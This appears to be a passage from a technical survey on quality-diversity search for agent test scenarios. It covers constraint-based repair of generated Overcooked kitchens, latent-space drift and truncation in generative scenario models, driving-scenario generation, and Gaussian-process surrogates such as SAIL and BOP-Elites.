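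A simpler objective would be to minimize the Hamming distance, which is the number of tiles that change. In one Zelda level, a solver with this objective replaced an enemy with a wall. A solver minimizing the edit distance instead swapped the enemy with a neighbouring wall tile, which kept the enemy in the level.

### A small kitchen

The kitchen on the left below has no pot, and two counters in the middle wall off the robot. C is a counter, O the onion dispenser, D the dish dispenser, S the serving point, P a pot, H the human, R the robot, and each dot is floor.

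```
Generated       Repair A        Repair B

C C O C C C     C C O C C C     C C O C C C
C H . C R C     C H . . R C     C H . C P C
C . . C . C     C . P C . C     C . . R . C
C D C C S C     C D C C S C     C D C C S C
```

In the generated kitchen, the human has to send out eight units of flow, but the wall blocks the three units meant for the robot, the floor tile below it and the serving point. The table gives the penalty for each of the main edits.

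| Edit | Cost | Adds a pot | Opens the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a counter with a pot | 20 | yes | no |
| Replace a wall counter with floor | 20 | no | yes |
| Do both | 40 | yes | yes |
| Swap a wall counter with the floor tile to its left | 2 | no | no |
| Repair A | 22 | yes | yes |
| Repair B | 22 | yes | yes |

Repair A deletes the upper wall counter, moves a floor tile two steps into the gap and puts the pot where that tile was. Repair B deletes the lower wall counter, moves the robot two steps into the gap and puts the pot where the robot stood. No valid repair has a lower cost. A new pot has to displace some object, at a cost of 20, and changing a single tile can't both add a pot and open the wall. At a cost of 21, an object could move one step into the gap, but the pot would then take its place next to the gap and block it.

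The program treats A and B as equally good, but B is a better test. In A, the free tiles form a single line, so the two cooks can never pass each other. Only the human can reach the dishes, and only the robot can reach the serving point. The flow constraints allow this because they don't account for the space the other cook takes up. Fontaine and colleagues note that their constraints don't cover free space in the shape of a line, but they found the constraints sufficient for large kitchens.

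### The Overcooked study

To deliver a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot, wait ten time steps, fetch a dish and carry the soup to the serving point. The team has 100 time steps to deliver two soups. Fontaine and colleagues trained a GAN on 77 kitchens based on levels from the commercial games, plus their mirror images. CMA-ME searched the GAN's 32-number codes, and the solver repaired each decoded kitchen before it was simulated. A search of 10,000 evaluations took 12 to 18 hours on 120 processors.

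The robot watches the human's movements, infers her subtask, such as fetching an onion, and chooses its own accordingly. The simulated human follows fixed priorities and ignores the robot. In the search for failures, f was the difference between the team's performance with this robot and with one that knew the human's subtask. A kitchen where everything is far apart slows both robots down, so distance alone doesn't produce a high score. The measures described how unevenly the two cooks shared the work.

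In one failure, the simulated human picked up an onion just as the robot filled the last free pot. She went to the pot and waited, blocking the robot's way. This is mainly a defect in the simulated human, whose rules did not cover the case. Another failure points to a defect in the robot. The cooks got stuck in a corridor, and a rule for such cases made them move at random. The human happened to step back towards the onion dispenser, so the robot wrongly inferred that she wanted an onion and didn't make way for her.

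A separate search looked for kitchens where the team did well, but with varying fluency, or how smoothly the cooks worked together. Fluency was measured by the share of time in which both cooks were active and the number of time steps in which they were stuck. Kitchens with long corridors had low fluency, while those with two pots and two onion dispensers within easy reach had high fluency. In a single run each, CMA-ME found 624 different kitchens and random sampling of codes found 563, so the generator and repair alone could fill most of this archive. Over five runs each, CMA-ME's coverage was significantly higher.

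The positions of kitchens in these archives depend on the simulated human. Fontaine and colleagues replaced 10% of the simulated human's actions with random ones and measured the fluency kitchens again. The rank correlation between the old and new values was 0.67 for shared activity and 0.76 for time stuck. Without added noise, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.92 rather than 1, because the rule for stuck cooks is itself random.

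They then had 27 people play with the robot online in 12 of the kitchens. Both cooks were active for significantly more of the time in the high-fluency kitchens than in the low-fluency ones. In the kitchens with uneven workloads, the gap between the cooks was significantly larger for ingredients and orders but not for plates. The time spent stuck didn't differ significantly between high-fluency and low-fluency kitchens, because people quickly gave way to the robot. Testers should therefore be careful with failures in which a simulated person refuses to move.

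### Side effects of repair

Many codes can lead to the same repaired scenario. For example, two Zelda levels were each missing a different piece of the outer wall and became identical once the solver filled the holes. Duplicates made up 14.9% of the repaired levels, but the GAN had produced 77% of these duplicates, so only about 3% of the levels were duplicates created by repair. The effect on a search could be larger, because an emitter samples codes close together. If a whole generation repairs to one kitchen, it gives the emitter no information about which direction to search.

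The emitter is also scored on a scenario that it did not propose. In the Overcooked search, it received its original code with the f and m of the repaired kitchen. If the solver added the narrow corridor that caused a failure, the emitter still moves towards the original code, but a slightly different code may need a different repair and lose the corridor. The archive also stores codes, and the solver may produce a different, equally small repair when a code is decoded later, so a tester should save the repaired layout as well.

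Bhatt and colleagues ran into a related problem in the package test. Their solver moves the packages to valid positions while minimizing the sum of squared distances moved. To prevent overlaps, it requires each package to be to the left of, to the right of, above or below every other one. A package proposed just outside a work area ends up at its edge, and so does one proposed a metre away. Since the repaired position is the same in both cases, the search can drift further and further outside the work area.

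Solving takes time, though often little compared with a simulation. A Zelda level took 0.13 seconds on average and a larger Pac-Man level 3.22 seconds. In *Arbitrarily Scalable Environment Generators via Neural Cellular Automata*, Zhang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) repaired warehouse layouts for teams of robots. A layout of 36 by 33 tiles took between 2 and 13 seconds, but one of 101 by 102 tiles took from 20 seconds to more than four hours. At four hours each, 10,000 repairs would occupy one machine for over four years. The researchers therefore used small warehouses to search for a generator and repaired a large warehouse only at the end.

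The solver enforces only the constraints it is given, so a repaired Zelda level can still be too difficult to finish. In a platform game such as Mario, reachability depends on the physics of jumping, which the program can only approximate with rules such as a maximum distance between platforms. Constraints can also be too strict. The kitchen program rules out any layout in which a counter separates the two cooks, although they could work there by passing items across it. Writing these programs also requires expertise. *Guided Game Level Repair via Explainable AI* (2024) uses a more general tool, Sturgeon, which translates constraints into a form that different solvers accept, so the same encoding can be used to both generate and repair levels.

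### Making the emitter pay for repairs

An emitter that proposes nearly valid scenarios depends less on the solver. To encourage this, Bhatt and colleagues subtracted a repair penalty from f during the search. A package far outside the work area then scores worse than one just outside it, which stops the drift. But the penalty can also decide which scenario is kept in a cell. Suppose two layouts fall in the same cell. One takes 80 seconds and has a repair penalty of 15, while the other takes 70 seconds and needs no repair. The second would be kept, with a score of 70 against 65, even though it is the milder failure. Bhatt and colleagues avoided this in the final archive of their surrogate-based searches by using the true f.

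The warehouse study used two archives for the same reason. Scores in the archive that guided the search included a bonus for similarity between the layout before and after repair, while scores in the other counted only the tasks the robots completed. The bonus made no significant difference in small warehouses. In a large warehouse with 1,400 robots, the generator trained with the strongest bonus avoided congestion in 90% of runs, compared with none for the generator trained without a bonus. The researchers attribute this to the solver, which disrupts regular patterns because it chooses arbitrarily among repairs that score equally well.

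In 2026, Zhao and colleagues applied the penalty only to the emitter's feedback. Their search varies 25 numbers, and the solver keeps each layout consistent with the robot's instruction, so a bowl described as next to the plate has to be near it. The emitter, which uses CMA-MAE's thresholds, receives

Δ = f(θ') − t − ‖θ' − θ‖²,

where θ is the proposed scenario, θ' the repaired one and t the threshold of the cell in which θ' lands. The archive stores θ' itself, and the penalty affects neither its f nor the threshold. When the emitter restarts from an elite, it therefore starts from a valid scenario. This wouldn't work directly with latent codes, because there may be no code that decodes to the repaired kitchen.

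The penalty is the square of the repair's length, so it hardly affects small repairs. A repair of length 0.1 is penalized by 0.01, while f, the share of four rollouts that fail, changes in steps of 0.25. The penalty matches the effect of one failed rollout only when the repair's length reaches 0.5. The emitter starts with a step size of 0.02 per parameter, so at first the penalty probably does little more than break ties between scenarios with the same f. Zhao and colleagues used the same repair in all the methods they compared but did not test their own method without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

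## Does a generative model make failures realistic, and what does it hide?

Repair guarantees that a kitchen obeys the rules in the solver, but not that it looks like a kitchen where anyone cooks. Generative models seem to solve this problem because they learn from real examples. However, a tester who calls a failure realistic could mean any of four things:

- The scenario is valid, so it meets the stated constraints.
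- It resembles the training data in style.
- It is probable, so the agent will meet something like it often enough to matter.
- It is reproducible, so the real agent would fail in the same situation outside the simulator.

A failure can have only some of these properties. The package layouts that only the simulated arm couldn't reach were valid and looked ordinary, but the failures weren't reproducible. The accident with the pot of boiling water is improbable, but it could happen with a real robot.

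A generative model mainly helps with resemblance, because it is trained to imitate examples. It helps with validity only indirectly; most of the Zelda GAN's levels, for example, were unplayable before repair. It doesn't affect reproducibility, which depends on the simulator.

Searching with a generative model doesn't measure how often the failures it finds would occur in the world. An archive of a hundred failures could represent an accident once in a thousand trips or once in a billion. Randomly drawn codes produce scenarios about as often as they occur in the world only if the training data is a fair sample of the world and the model has learned it well. RILaST's decoder, for example, learned from scenarios selected for their difficulty, so its typical road is deliberately unusual. The search then skews the sample further by keeping codes that led to failures instead of drawing them at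 random.

### How a search leaves the learned region

During training, a GAN usually receives codes drawn from a standard normal distribution. The length, or norm, of a code with d numbers is close to √d. For d = 512, the average length is 22.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.7, so nearly every training code has a length between 20 and 25. A code with a length of 30 is more than ten standard deviations above the average. The decoder still turns it into a scenario, but it was never trained to produce sensible scenarios from codes that long.

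Random changes move codes away from the origin even if longer codes don't score better. A random step in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the code, so noise of size σ adds about σ²d to the squared length. With σ = 0.2 and d = 512, each step adds about 20, so a typical code reaches a length of 30 after 19 steps. An elite in MAP-Elites can easily have more than 19 ancestors.

The search may also be rewarded for leaving the region where outputs resemble the training data. Fontaine and Nikolaidis note that images outside StyleGAN's training distribution can get high scores from CLIP, the network that compares images with text. The measures encourage such images too, because covering the measure space requires some images that match a text poorly, and unrealistic images easily do. In a failure search, a shape that resembles no real object may well confuse the agent's vision and receive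 a high objective value f.

In their 2021 StyleGAN experiments, Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that small changes to the settings made every method, including CMA-MEGA, stray too far from the mean of the latent space. Many of the resulting images had artifacts or looked unrealistic. In their 2023 experiments, every gradient-free method eventually drifted out of the learned region, but CMA-MAE stayed inside longer, which they attribute to its low archive learning rate. To make their sample images, they restarted CMA-MAE's emitters every 50 iterations. This interrupts the drift, but an emitter can restart from an elite that has already drifted.

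### Norm limits and truncation

A more direct remedy, which Fontaine and Nikolaidis suggested in 2021, is to confine the search to a sphere of radius √d. The program can do this by rescaling each code:

z ← √d z/‖z‖.

Rescaling also corrects codes that are too short, such as the midpoint between two random codes, whose length is only about 16. But length is a crude test, because a code with 22.6 in one position and zeros everywhere else passes it, even though random sampling would practically never produce one. Like repair, rescaling can let the emitter keep drifting, because codes of length 30 and 60 in the same direction decode to the same scenario.

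The limit also has to suit the latent space. According to *Improving Inversion and Generation Diversity in StyleGAN using a Gaussianized Latent Space* (2020), StyleGAN draws a code z from a sphere and converts it into a second code, w, which researchers use more often. A limit of √d has no particular meaning for w. Some searches use an extended space in which different layers of the generator can receive different versions of w. A code in this space can reproduce an ordinary face but still lie in a region where blending it with other codes gives bad images.

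Truncation moves every code towards the average code w̄:

w' = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0.5 each code moves halfway to the average. Lowering ψ makes the images more plausible but also more alike. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco measured this trade-off in tests of image classifiers in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026). They generated an image from a random code, applied truncation, and then blended in the code of a different class until the classifier's prediction changed. Two people judged whether the image still showed the original class. If it did, the classifier's mistake counted as a valid failure.

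The table gives results for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small color photographs (CIFAR-10). Diversity is the average perceptual difference between valid images.

| Images | ψ | Valid, out of 25 | Diversity | Valid failures per 100 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.0 | 11 | 0.194 | 2.2 |
| Digits | 0.6 | 20 | 0.152 | 4.4 |
| Digits | 0.5 | 17 | 0.143 | 3.8 |
| Clothing | 1.0 | 23 | 0.240 | 5.3 |
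| Clothing | 0.6 | 24 | 0.166 | 6.1 |
| Clothing | 0.5 | 25 | 0.170 | 4.8 |
| Photographs | 1.0 | 13 | 0.424 | 4.7 |
| Photographs | 0.6 | 17 | 0.383 | 10.7 |
| Photographs | 0.5 | 16 | 0.338 | 13.5 |

Moderate truncation (ψ = 0.6) clearly helped with digits, raising the share of valid images from almost half to four fifths. It reduced diversity by 22% for digits, 31% for clothing and 10% for photographs. With only 25 images per setting, the differences between ψ = 0.6 and ψ = 0.5 could easily be due to chance. Merabishvili and colleagues also tried lowering ψ separately for each code, only as far as necessary to get an acceptable image. For digits, this gave 9.3 valid failures per 100 codes and a diversity of 0.252, both better than any fixed setting. For photographs, it was hardly better than no truncation.

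These experiments used small images and classifiers, not agents, and drew the starting codes at random. An emitter that varies w directly could undo the truncation by proposing codes further from the average, so it would also need a distance limit. With this limit, a measure that changes in proportion to the code would cover only 60% of its previous range at ψ = 0.6, leaving the outer cells of the archive empty.

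### What the generator cannot produce

Even a search that stays inside the learned region can find only what the generator can produce. Suppose one real street scene in 2,000 contains a trailer that has come loose. A training set of 1,000 independent scenes then contains no such trailer with a probability of

(1 − 1/2,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%.

The training set would need about 6,000 scenes to have a 95% chance of containing even one example. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviews 91 studies and lists poor generalization to underrepresented data among the common limitations.

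The model may also drop features that occur in its training data. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) reports that a GAN trained on photographs of churches left people, cars and fences out of its images. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) notes that generators tend to omit a whole class of objects instead of drawing it badly. A tester who looks through the generated scenes may therefore see nothing wrong.

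One likely cause, given in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018), is that GAN training can behave like minimizing the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(model ‖ data), which penalizes implausible outputs heavily but omissions only lightly. If a model left out the loose trailers but reproduced everything else in the right proportions, this divergence would be −log(1 − 1/2,000), or about 0.0005, while KL(data ‖ model) would be infinite. VAE training is closer to minimizing KL(data ‖ model), so it discourages omissions more, but a poor reconstruction of one scene in 2,000 still hardly changes the average loss.

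*Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) finds that when a GAN is trained with less randomness, its generator drops few features and tends to reproduce the training images almost exactly. Such a generator gives the tester little beyond the recordings she already has.

Common quality scores may not reveal the problem. In an experiment from *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021), zeros replaced a growing share of the other digits in a set of generated images. The standard precision and recall scores did not change until the other digits had disappeared. A feature that has become rare but not impossible is less of a problem for a search than for random sampling, because a search can stay in the small region of codes that produces the feature once it has found that region.

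### Why a cell is empty

In an archive that keeps only failures, a cell may be empty because the agent handles every scenario of that kind, because the search missed the failures, or because no latent code decodes to such a failure. For each explanation, the table shows the results a tester should expect from four tests if it alone is true.

| Test | Safe agent | Weak search | Limited generator |
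|---|---|---|---|
| Build scenarios for the cell without the generator and run the agent | passes | fails some | fails some |
| Look for codes that decode to these scenarios | finds them | finds them | finds no close match |
| Give the agent a fault that such scenarios would expose, and search again | cell fills | cell stays empty | cell stays empty |
| Search again with a much larger budget | cell stays empty | cell fills | cell stays empty |

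Scenarios built by hand or taken from recordings are a sensible first test because they test the agent directly. If the agent passes many varied ones, the gap in the archive matters less. A few passes are weak evidence, since the failures may occupy only a small part of the cell.

To look for a matching code, the tester can encode the target scenario with a VAE's encoder, then adjust the code until the decoded scenario is as close as possible to the target. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* does something similar with real photographs, although it inverts a layer of the generator instead of the whole network. Objects missing from the reconstruction show what the generator can't generate. Finding a code is stronger evidence than failing to find one, because the search may miss a code that exists.

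Planting a fault in the agent tests the search and the generator together. For example, if the tester makes a car ignore traffic from the left, the cells for collisions on that side should fill. If they do, finding those cells empty for the original car is better evidence that it is safe there. However, the faulty car may be easier to make crash than one with a subtle weakness.

Another test requires no simulator runs. The tester decodes 10,000 random latent codes and counts how many of the scenarios contain the feature. If none do, its rate under random sampling is probably below 3 in 10,000, though some code may still produce it. Fontaine and Nikolaidis make the same distinction for faces, noting that a model may be able to produce a certain type of face even though its latent space leads a gradient search away from it. They suggest that a search with the missing feature as a measure could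 help show whether the model can't produce the feature or the latent space makes it hard to find.

### Starting from recorded traffic

A driving test can avoid the generator's blind spots by changing recordings directly. *CaDRE* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) took three 15-second scenes from nuPlan, a driving dataset, and altered the path of one car near the tested car. It first computed the steering and acceleration that reproduce the recorded path, then used the search to add a bounded change to both at every time step. The objective is 1 if the altered car hits the tested car, 0 if it hits a different car, and otherwise rises as it gets closer to the tested car.

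The archive has 4,000 cells, and its measures are the average size of the steering change, the time of impact and the angle of impact. The search uses CMA-ME with a new restart rule. The rule chooses elite i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/τ), where rᵢ is the share of empty cells around it. A low τ favors elites at the edge of the explored area.

CaDRE filled 54% to 57% of the archive in the three scenes, while the best alternative in each scene filled 27% to 29%. None of the alternatives was a quality-diversity algorithm, so the comparison doesn't show how much the restart rule helped. In a separate test with five cars, one of two values of τ raised the total QD-score by about 7% over ordinary restarts, and the other left it unchanged.

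Huang and colleagues report no separate realism score and rely on limiting changes to ±2 for acceleration and ±22.5° for steering. In the bicycle model, a car with a 3-meter wheelbase and its wheels at 22.5° would accelerate sideways at about 14 m/s² when traveling at 10 meters per second, which is more than ordinary tires can provide. The search also ignores lanes and barriers. The tested driver was a simple rule that reacts only to cars within 5 meters ahead, but it needs about 7 meters to stop from 10 meters per second at its braking rate of 7 m/s². Many of the failures may therefore come from this crude driver.

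### Learning from dangerous traffic

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few dangerous moments. In *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a VAE on about 10,000 ordinary scenes, 500 real dangerous ones and 10,000 simulated dangerous ones. A second network then learned a flow, which gradually moves an ordinary scene's latent code into the region of dangerous codes. Stopping the flow partway gives a less dangerous scene.

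Gong and colleagues measured realism by comparing the speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of the generated cars with those in real dangerous scenes held out of training. They also measured the distance between the generated and real paths. Real dangerous scenes are a better standard than ordinary traffic, where hard braking would look unrealistic because it is rare. Their method matched real motion more closely than the gradient-based Strive did. The two methods produced near misses at similar rates, but Strive produced collisions more often, in 7.0% of its scenes.

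The mix of training data strongly affected the results, which were best when 40 to 60% of the dangerous training scenes were real. With that mix, 58.3% of generated scenes contained near misses. These scores measure how dangerous the traffic is, but they don't measure whether a particular driving system fails in it.

### Tuning a generator on the simulator's results

In *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset to place cars on a map and give each one a destination. To target a particular driving system, they then used reinforcement learning to tune only the part of the model that places one additional car. The reward was highest when the tested car caused a collision and smaller for near misses. A penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence kept the tuned model close to the original.

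The tuned model was tested with 12 combinations of driving systems. The tested car came within three seconds of a collision in 5.64% of scenes, compared with 1.26% when scenes started from recordings. It caused a collision in 0.97%, compared with 0.15%. Sampling about eight scenes from the untuned model and keeping the most dangerous one worked about as well. This took eight times as much computation per scene but required no tuning. The tuning didn't transfer to driving systems not used during tuning.

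Wu and colleagues measured realism with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Tuning lowered the divergence from real traffic only slightly, from 0.18 to 0.16 for speed and from 0.19 to 0.17 for distance to the destination, in their scaled units. However, the tests for dangerous events also required the tested car to have a distant destination, and with that requirement the divergences were 1.18 and 3.24. The low values therefore don't describe the scenes that produced the failures.

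That shift doesn't make the scenes implausible. The tested car never moves in about a fifth of the recordings, so leaving those recordings out changes the distribution of speeds. The divergence doesn't show whether such a change is useful or unrealistic. It also covers all the vehicles in a scene, so one strangely placed car has little effect on it.

### Modelling how likely each failure is

In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the distribution of failures. The car under test crosses an intersection while a second car approaches, and a noisy sensor reports the second car's position and speed. A scenario is a sequence of 23 sensor errors. The diffusion model generates these sequences, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on the 10% that came closest to a collision. Repeating this brings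 its samples closer to collisions.

Wang and colleagues ran hundreds of millions of random simulations over three weeks to find the true distribution of failures. They then gave the generated failures two scores. Density is high when generated failures resemble common ones in the true distribution, and recall, which the paper calls coverage, is high when they represent its full variety. The table lists the diffusion model first, then the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a Gaussian to the failures.

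| Second car comes from | Failures per million random runs | Share of generated samples that fail | Density | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 21.3%; 0% | 0.90; none | 0.80; none |
| North | 757 | 0.5%; 1.3% | 0.96; 0.67 | 0.90; 0.48 |
| West | 21.7 | 0.9%; 0.7% | 0.87; 0.77 | 0.43; 0.24 |
| East | 92.5 | 1.6%; 1.4% | 0.89; 0.64 | 0.78; 0.38 |

The diffusion model represents the failures better in every case, although it still misses much of their variety when the second car comes from the west. Of the driving methods compared here, it is the only one whose realism score accounts for how common each kind of failure is. That frequency depends on the assumed sensor errors, which are Gaussian and independent from one moment to the next. Wang and colleagues set the size of these errors to get a reasonable failure rate, not to match a real sensor. A real sensor that stops detecting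 a car may stay wrong for several seconds, so the most likely failures could be quite different.

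## How do Gaussian processes save simulator runs?

A surrogate is a model that uses little compute to predict a simulator's result from earlier results. In the two minutes it takes to simulate one package scenario, a fast surrogate can make thousands of predictions, so a search can try most scenarios on the surrogate and simulate only the promising ones. But a surrogate is reliable only near the scenarios in its data, and a search that simply maximizes the surrogate's predictions will often end up where they are too high. A Gaussian process helps avoid this because each of its predictions comes with a margin of error.

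### Predictions with a margin of error

A Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. A function called the kernel defines how similar two scenarios are. A common choice is

k(θ, θ') = exp(−‖θ − θ'‖² / 2ℓ²),

which is 1 for identical scenarios and approaches 0 as they get further apart. The length scale ℓ sets how quickly it falls.

Suppose the simulator has run N scenarios, and the list **f** contains their scores. Let K be the N × N matrix of kernel values between these scenarios, and let **k** be the list of kernel values between each of them and an untried scenario θ. The model's prediction for θ is a normal distribution with

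mean μ(θ) = **k**ᵀK⁻¹**f** and variance σ²(θ) = k(θ, θ) − **k**ᵀK⁻¹**k**.

The mean is a weighted sum of the earlier scores, and the variance shrinks as θ gets closer to scenarios the simulator has already run. If there is only one earlier scenario and it scored 1, the mean is k and the variance is 1 − k². The prediction is then 0.995 ± 0.10 a tenth of a length scale away, 0.61 ± 0.80 one length scale away, and about 0.01 ± 1.00 three length scales away, which is almost the same as before the model had any data. These formulas assume that scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, so programs usually rescale the scores first.

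The model can also fit a separate length scale to the data for each parameter. A long length scale means that the parameter hardly affects the score.

An acquisition function combines the mean and the standard deviation into one number that estimates how useful it would be to simulate θ. Bayesian optimization simulates the scenario with the highest value, refits the model and repeats. One widely used acquisition function is the upper confidence bound, μ + κσ, where κ sets the weight given to uncertainty. With κ = 1, a scenario predicted at 0.5 ± 0.2 scores 0.7, while one predicted at 0.6 ± 0.05 scores 0.65. The search simulates the first, despite its lower prediction, because its greater uncertainty means it could turn out more severe. If κ were below two thirds, the search would simulate the second.

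### SAIL fills an archive with candidates

Ordinary Bayesian optimization looks for one best solution. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2017), in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, combined it with MAP-Elites. Applied to scenarios, their algorithm, SAIL, works like this:

1. Simulate some scenarios spread evenly through parameter space, and fit a Gaussian process to their scores.
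2. Run MAP-Elites with the upper confidence bound in place of f. This requires no simulator runs, and it fills an archive with the scenario most worth simulating in each cell.
3. Pick a few cells spread evenly over the archive, simulate their elites and refit the model. Then return to step 2.
4. When the budget runs out, run MAP-Elites once more with the predicted mean alone. The result, called a prediction map, is the model's best guess for every cell.

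Gaier and colleagues first tested SAIL on the cross-section of an aircraft wing. The search varied ten parameters to reduce drag without losing lift or changing the area. The two measures were the height of the cross-section's highest point and that point's position along the cross-section, divided into a grid of 25 by 25 cells. SAIL started with 50 simulated designs and added ten at a time until it reached 1,000.

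To find out how good a design could be in each cell, they also ran CMA-ES separately in each of the 577 cells that designs could fill. Twenty repetitions took about 11.5 million evaluations in total. SAIL's designs scored within 5% of the best known design in nearly half of the cells. MAP-Elites did worse even with 100,000 evaluations, a hundred times SAIL's budget. But the score depends on the logarithm of the drag, so a 5% gap in score can be a larger gap in drag.

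Choosing which designs to simulate also improved the model. Its mean squared error on the best known designs was about a tenth that of a model fitted to evenly spread samples. Gaier and colleagues were unsure how much this extra accuracy matters to the search.

Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018), in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, used a slower simulator to design the shell of a streamlined bicycle. The search varied 16 parameters, and the measures were volume and curvature. Simulating 1,000 shells took more than a day, while all the modelling took less than 20 minutes. They estimate that running MAP-Elites for 100,000 evaluations would have taken over four months, so they could not make that comparison. Instead, they ran SAIL with two ways of describing a shell, and the results agreed within 5% in more than two thirds of the cells. This agreement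 makes the map more credible but doesn't prove that the shells are close to the best possible.

SAIL tries out nearly a million candidates per run and has to know the measures of each one without simulating it. In the package test, this rules out using the highest probability the robot gives to a wrong package as a measure, because finding that probability requires a simulation.

### BOP-Elites predicts the cell as well

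*BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Algorithm for Quality-Diversity Search* (Kent and Branke, 2020) removed this restriction by fitting one Gaussian process to the objective and another to the measure. Its acquisition function estimates how much one more simulation would add to the QD-score.

If a scenario θ lands in cell c, whose elite scores f_c, the QD-score rises by the archive improvement f − f_c whenever that is positive. Before the simulation, f is uncertain, so write it as f = μ + σx, where x is a standard normal number. The scenario beats the elite when x is greater than −z, with z = (μ − f_c)/σ. Averaging the gain over all such x gives the expected improvement:

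EI_c = (μ − f_c)Φ(z) + σφ(z),

where φ is the standard normal bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. With an elite at 0.6, the scenario predicted at 0.5 ± 0.2 has an expected improvement of 0.040, and the one predicted at 0.6 ± 0.05 has 0.020.

The cell is uncertain too. If the model predicts measure j as μⱼ ± sⱼ and the cell runs from aⱼ to bⱼ along that measure, the probability of landing in the cell is

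P_c = Π [Φ((bⱼ − μⱼ)/sⱼ) − Φ((aⱼ − μⱼ)/sⱼ)],

where the product runs over the measures. Weighting each cell's expected improvement by this probability gives the acquisition function, called the expected joint improvement of elites:

EJIE(θ) = Σ P_c EI_c, with the sum over all cells.

This assumes that the prediction errors are independent. In a failure search they may not be, because when a run is slower than predicted, the robot may also have been more mistaken than predicted.

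Suppose an archive has two cells, divided at a measure value of 0.5. The left cell has an elite with an objective value of 0.6, and the right cell is empty. For a new scenario, the model predicts an objective of f = 0.5 ± 0.2 and a measure of m = 0.48 ± 0.04. The scenario has a 69% chance of landing in the left cell, where the expected improvement is 0.04, and a 31% chance of landing in the right cell, where the expected improvement is 0.50. Its overall expected improvement is 0.69 × 0.04 + 0.31 × 0.50 ≈ 0.18. A method that assigned the scenario to the left cell would give it an expected improvement of 0.04.

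The same calculation misdirects the search if no scenario can reach the right cell. The model keeps giving that cell some probability, and because the cell stays empty, scenarios near the border keep looking valuable. *BOP-Elites, a Bayesian Optimisation Approach to Quality Diversity Search with Black-Box descriptor functions* (Kent, Gaier and colleagues, 2023) therefore ignores cells whose probability is below a cut-off. The cut-off starts at one divided by the number of cells and rises towards one half as the model collects data. In the example, a cut-off of 0.35 would remove the empty cell from the sum. This may also delay the discovery of cells that are merely hard to reach.

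### How much BOP-Elites saves

The 2020 tests were small, with one parameter, one measure and five cells. Starting from five random samples, the algorithm came close to the best solution in every cell by its 13th iteration on average. A version that cycled through the cells was slower because it kept sampling cells where it had already found the best solution.

The 2023 tests used two larger problems, a simulated arm with four joints and the wing from the SAIL experiments. The table shows average QD-scores over 100 runs on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. SPHEN is a version of SAIL that predicts the measures with Gaussian processes but ignores the uncertainty of those predictions.

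| Method | Evaluations | Arm, measures known | Arm, measures predicted | Wing, measures known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOP-Elites | 1,250 | 504 | 500 | 2,207 |
| SAIL | 1,250 | 484 | not run | 1,833 |
| SPHEN | 1,250 | not run | 464 | not run |
| MAP-Elites | 1,250 | 140 | 140 | 293 |
| MAP-Elites | 50,000 | 493 | 493 | 2,059 |

BOP-Elites scored higher than MAP-Elites even when MAP-Elites had forty times as many evaluations. In one typical run on the arm, MAP-Elites overtook it only after about 100,000 evaluations. The lead over SAIL on the arm was much smaller, at about 4%. Kent and colleagues attribute this lead to how SAIL picks cells, because SAIL can run simulations on cells with little room for improvement. On the wing, some designs make the flow simulator fail, and BOP-Elites learned to avoid them by using a separate model to predict which designs are valid. It proposed 83 invalid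 designs per run on average, compared with 373 for SAIL.

With 2,500 cells, 1,250 evaluations can't fill the archive. Kent and colleagues used the models from a search with 625 cells to predict a solution for each of the 2,500. When they checked these predictions on the arm, the QD-score was 1,765, slightly above the 1,742 that MAP-Elites reached with 50,000 evaluations. A tester would have to do the same check before reporting any failures, because a predicted failure is unconfirmed until the simulator has run it. That would take up to 2,500 more runs, twice the original budget.

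These problems suit Gaussian processes well because they have at most ten parameters and return the same result every time. None of them involves an agent, and the comparison leaves out CMA-ME and its successors.

### Jumps at a collision

A small change to a scenario can turn a near miss into a collision, but a smooth kernel assumes that similar scenarios have similar scores. The variance formula doesn't include the scores **f**, so for a given length scale, the predicted variance near a collision is the same as it would be if nothing had gone wrong there. Refitting can shorten the length scale once the data includes a jump, but each simulation then provides less information about nearby scenarios in the rest of the space.

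A rougher kernel reduces the problem. The Matérn 1/2 kernel, exp(−‖θ − θ'‖/ℓ), falls steeply even at short distances. Suppose a safe scenario scored 0, and a collision that scores 1 lies a tenth of a length scale away. With the smooth kernel, the model predicts 0 ± 0.10 there, so the collision is ten standard deviations from the prediction. The rough kernel widens the prediction to 0 ± 0.43, which puts the collision just over two standard deviations away. However, the model with the rough kernel learns less from each run where the score really is smooth.

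In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023), Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues use this kernel for tests that return only pass or fail. They code a pass as 0 and a failure as 1, then move both values slightly inside that range. They treat each value as a failure probability p and fit the Gaussian process to its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Converting a prediction back from log-odds always gives a p between 0 and 1. The product p(1 − p) is highest at p = 0.5, so an acquisition function based on it selects tests near the predicted boundary between passing and failing. A second acquisition function explores uncertain regions, and a third samples predicted failures.

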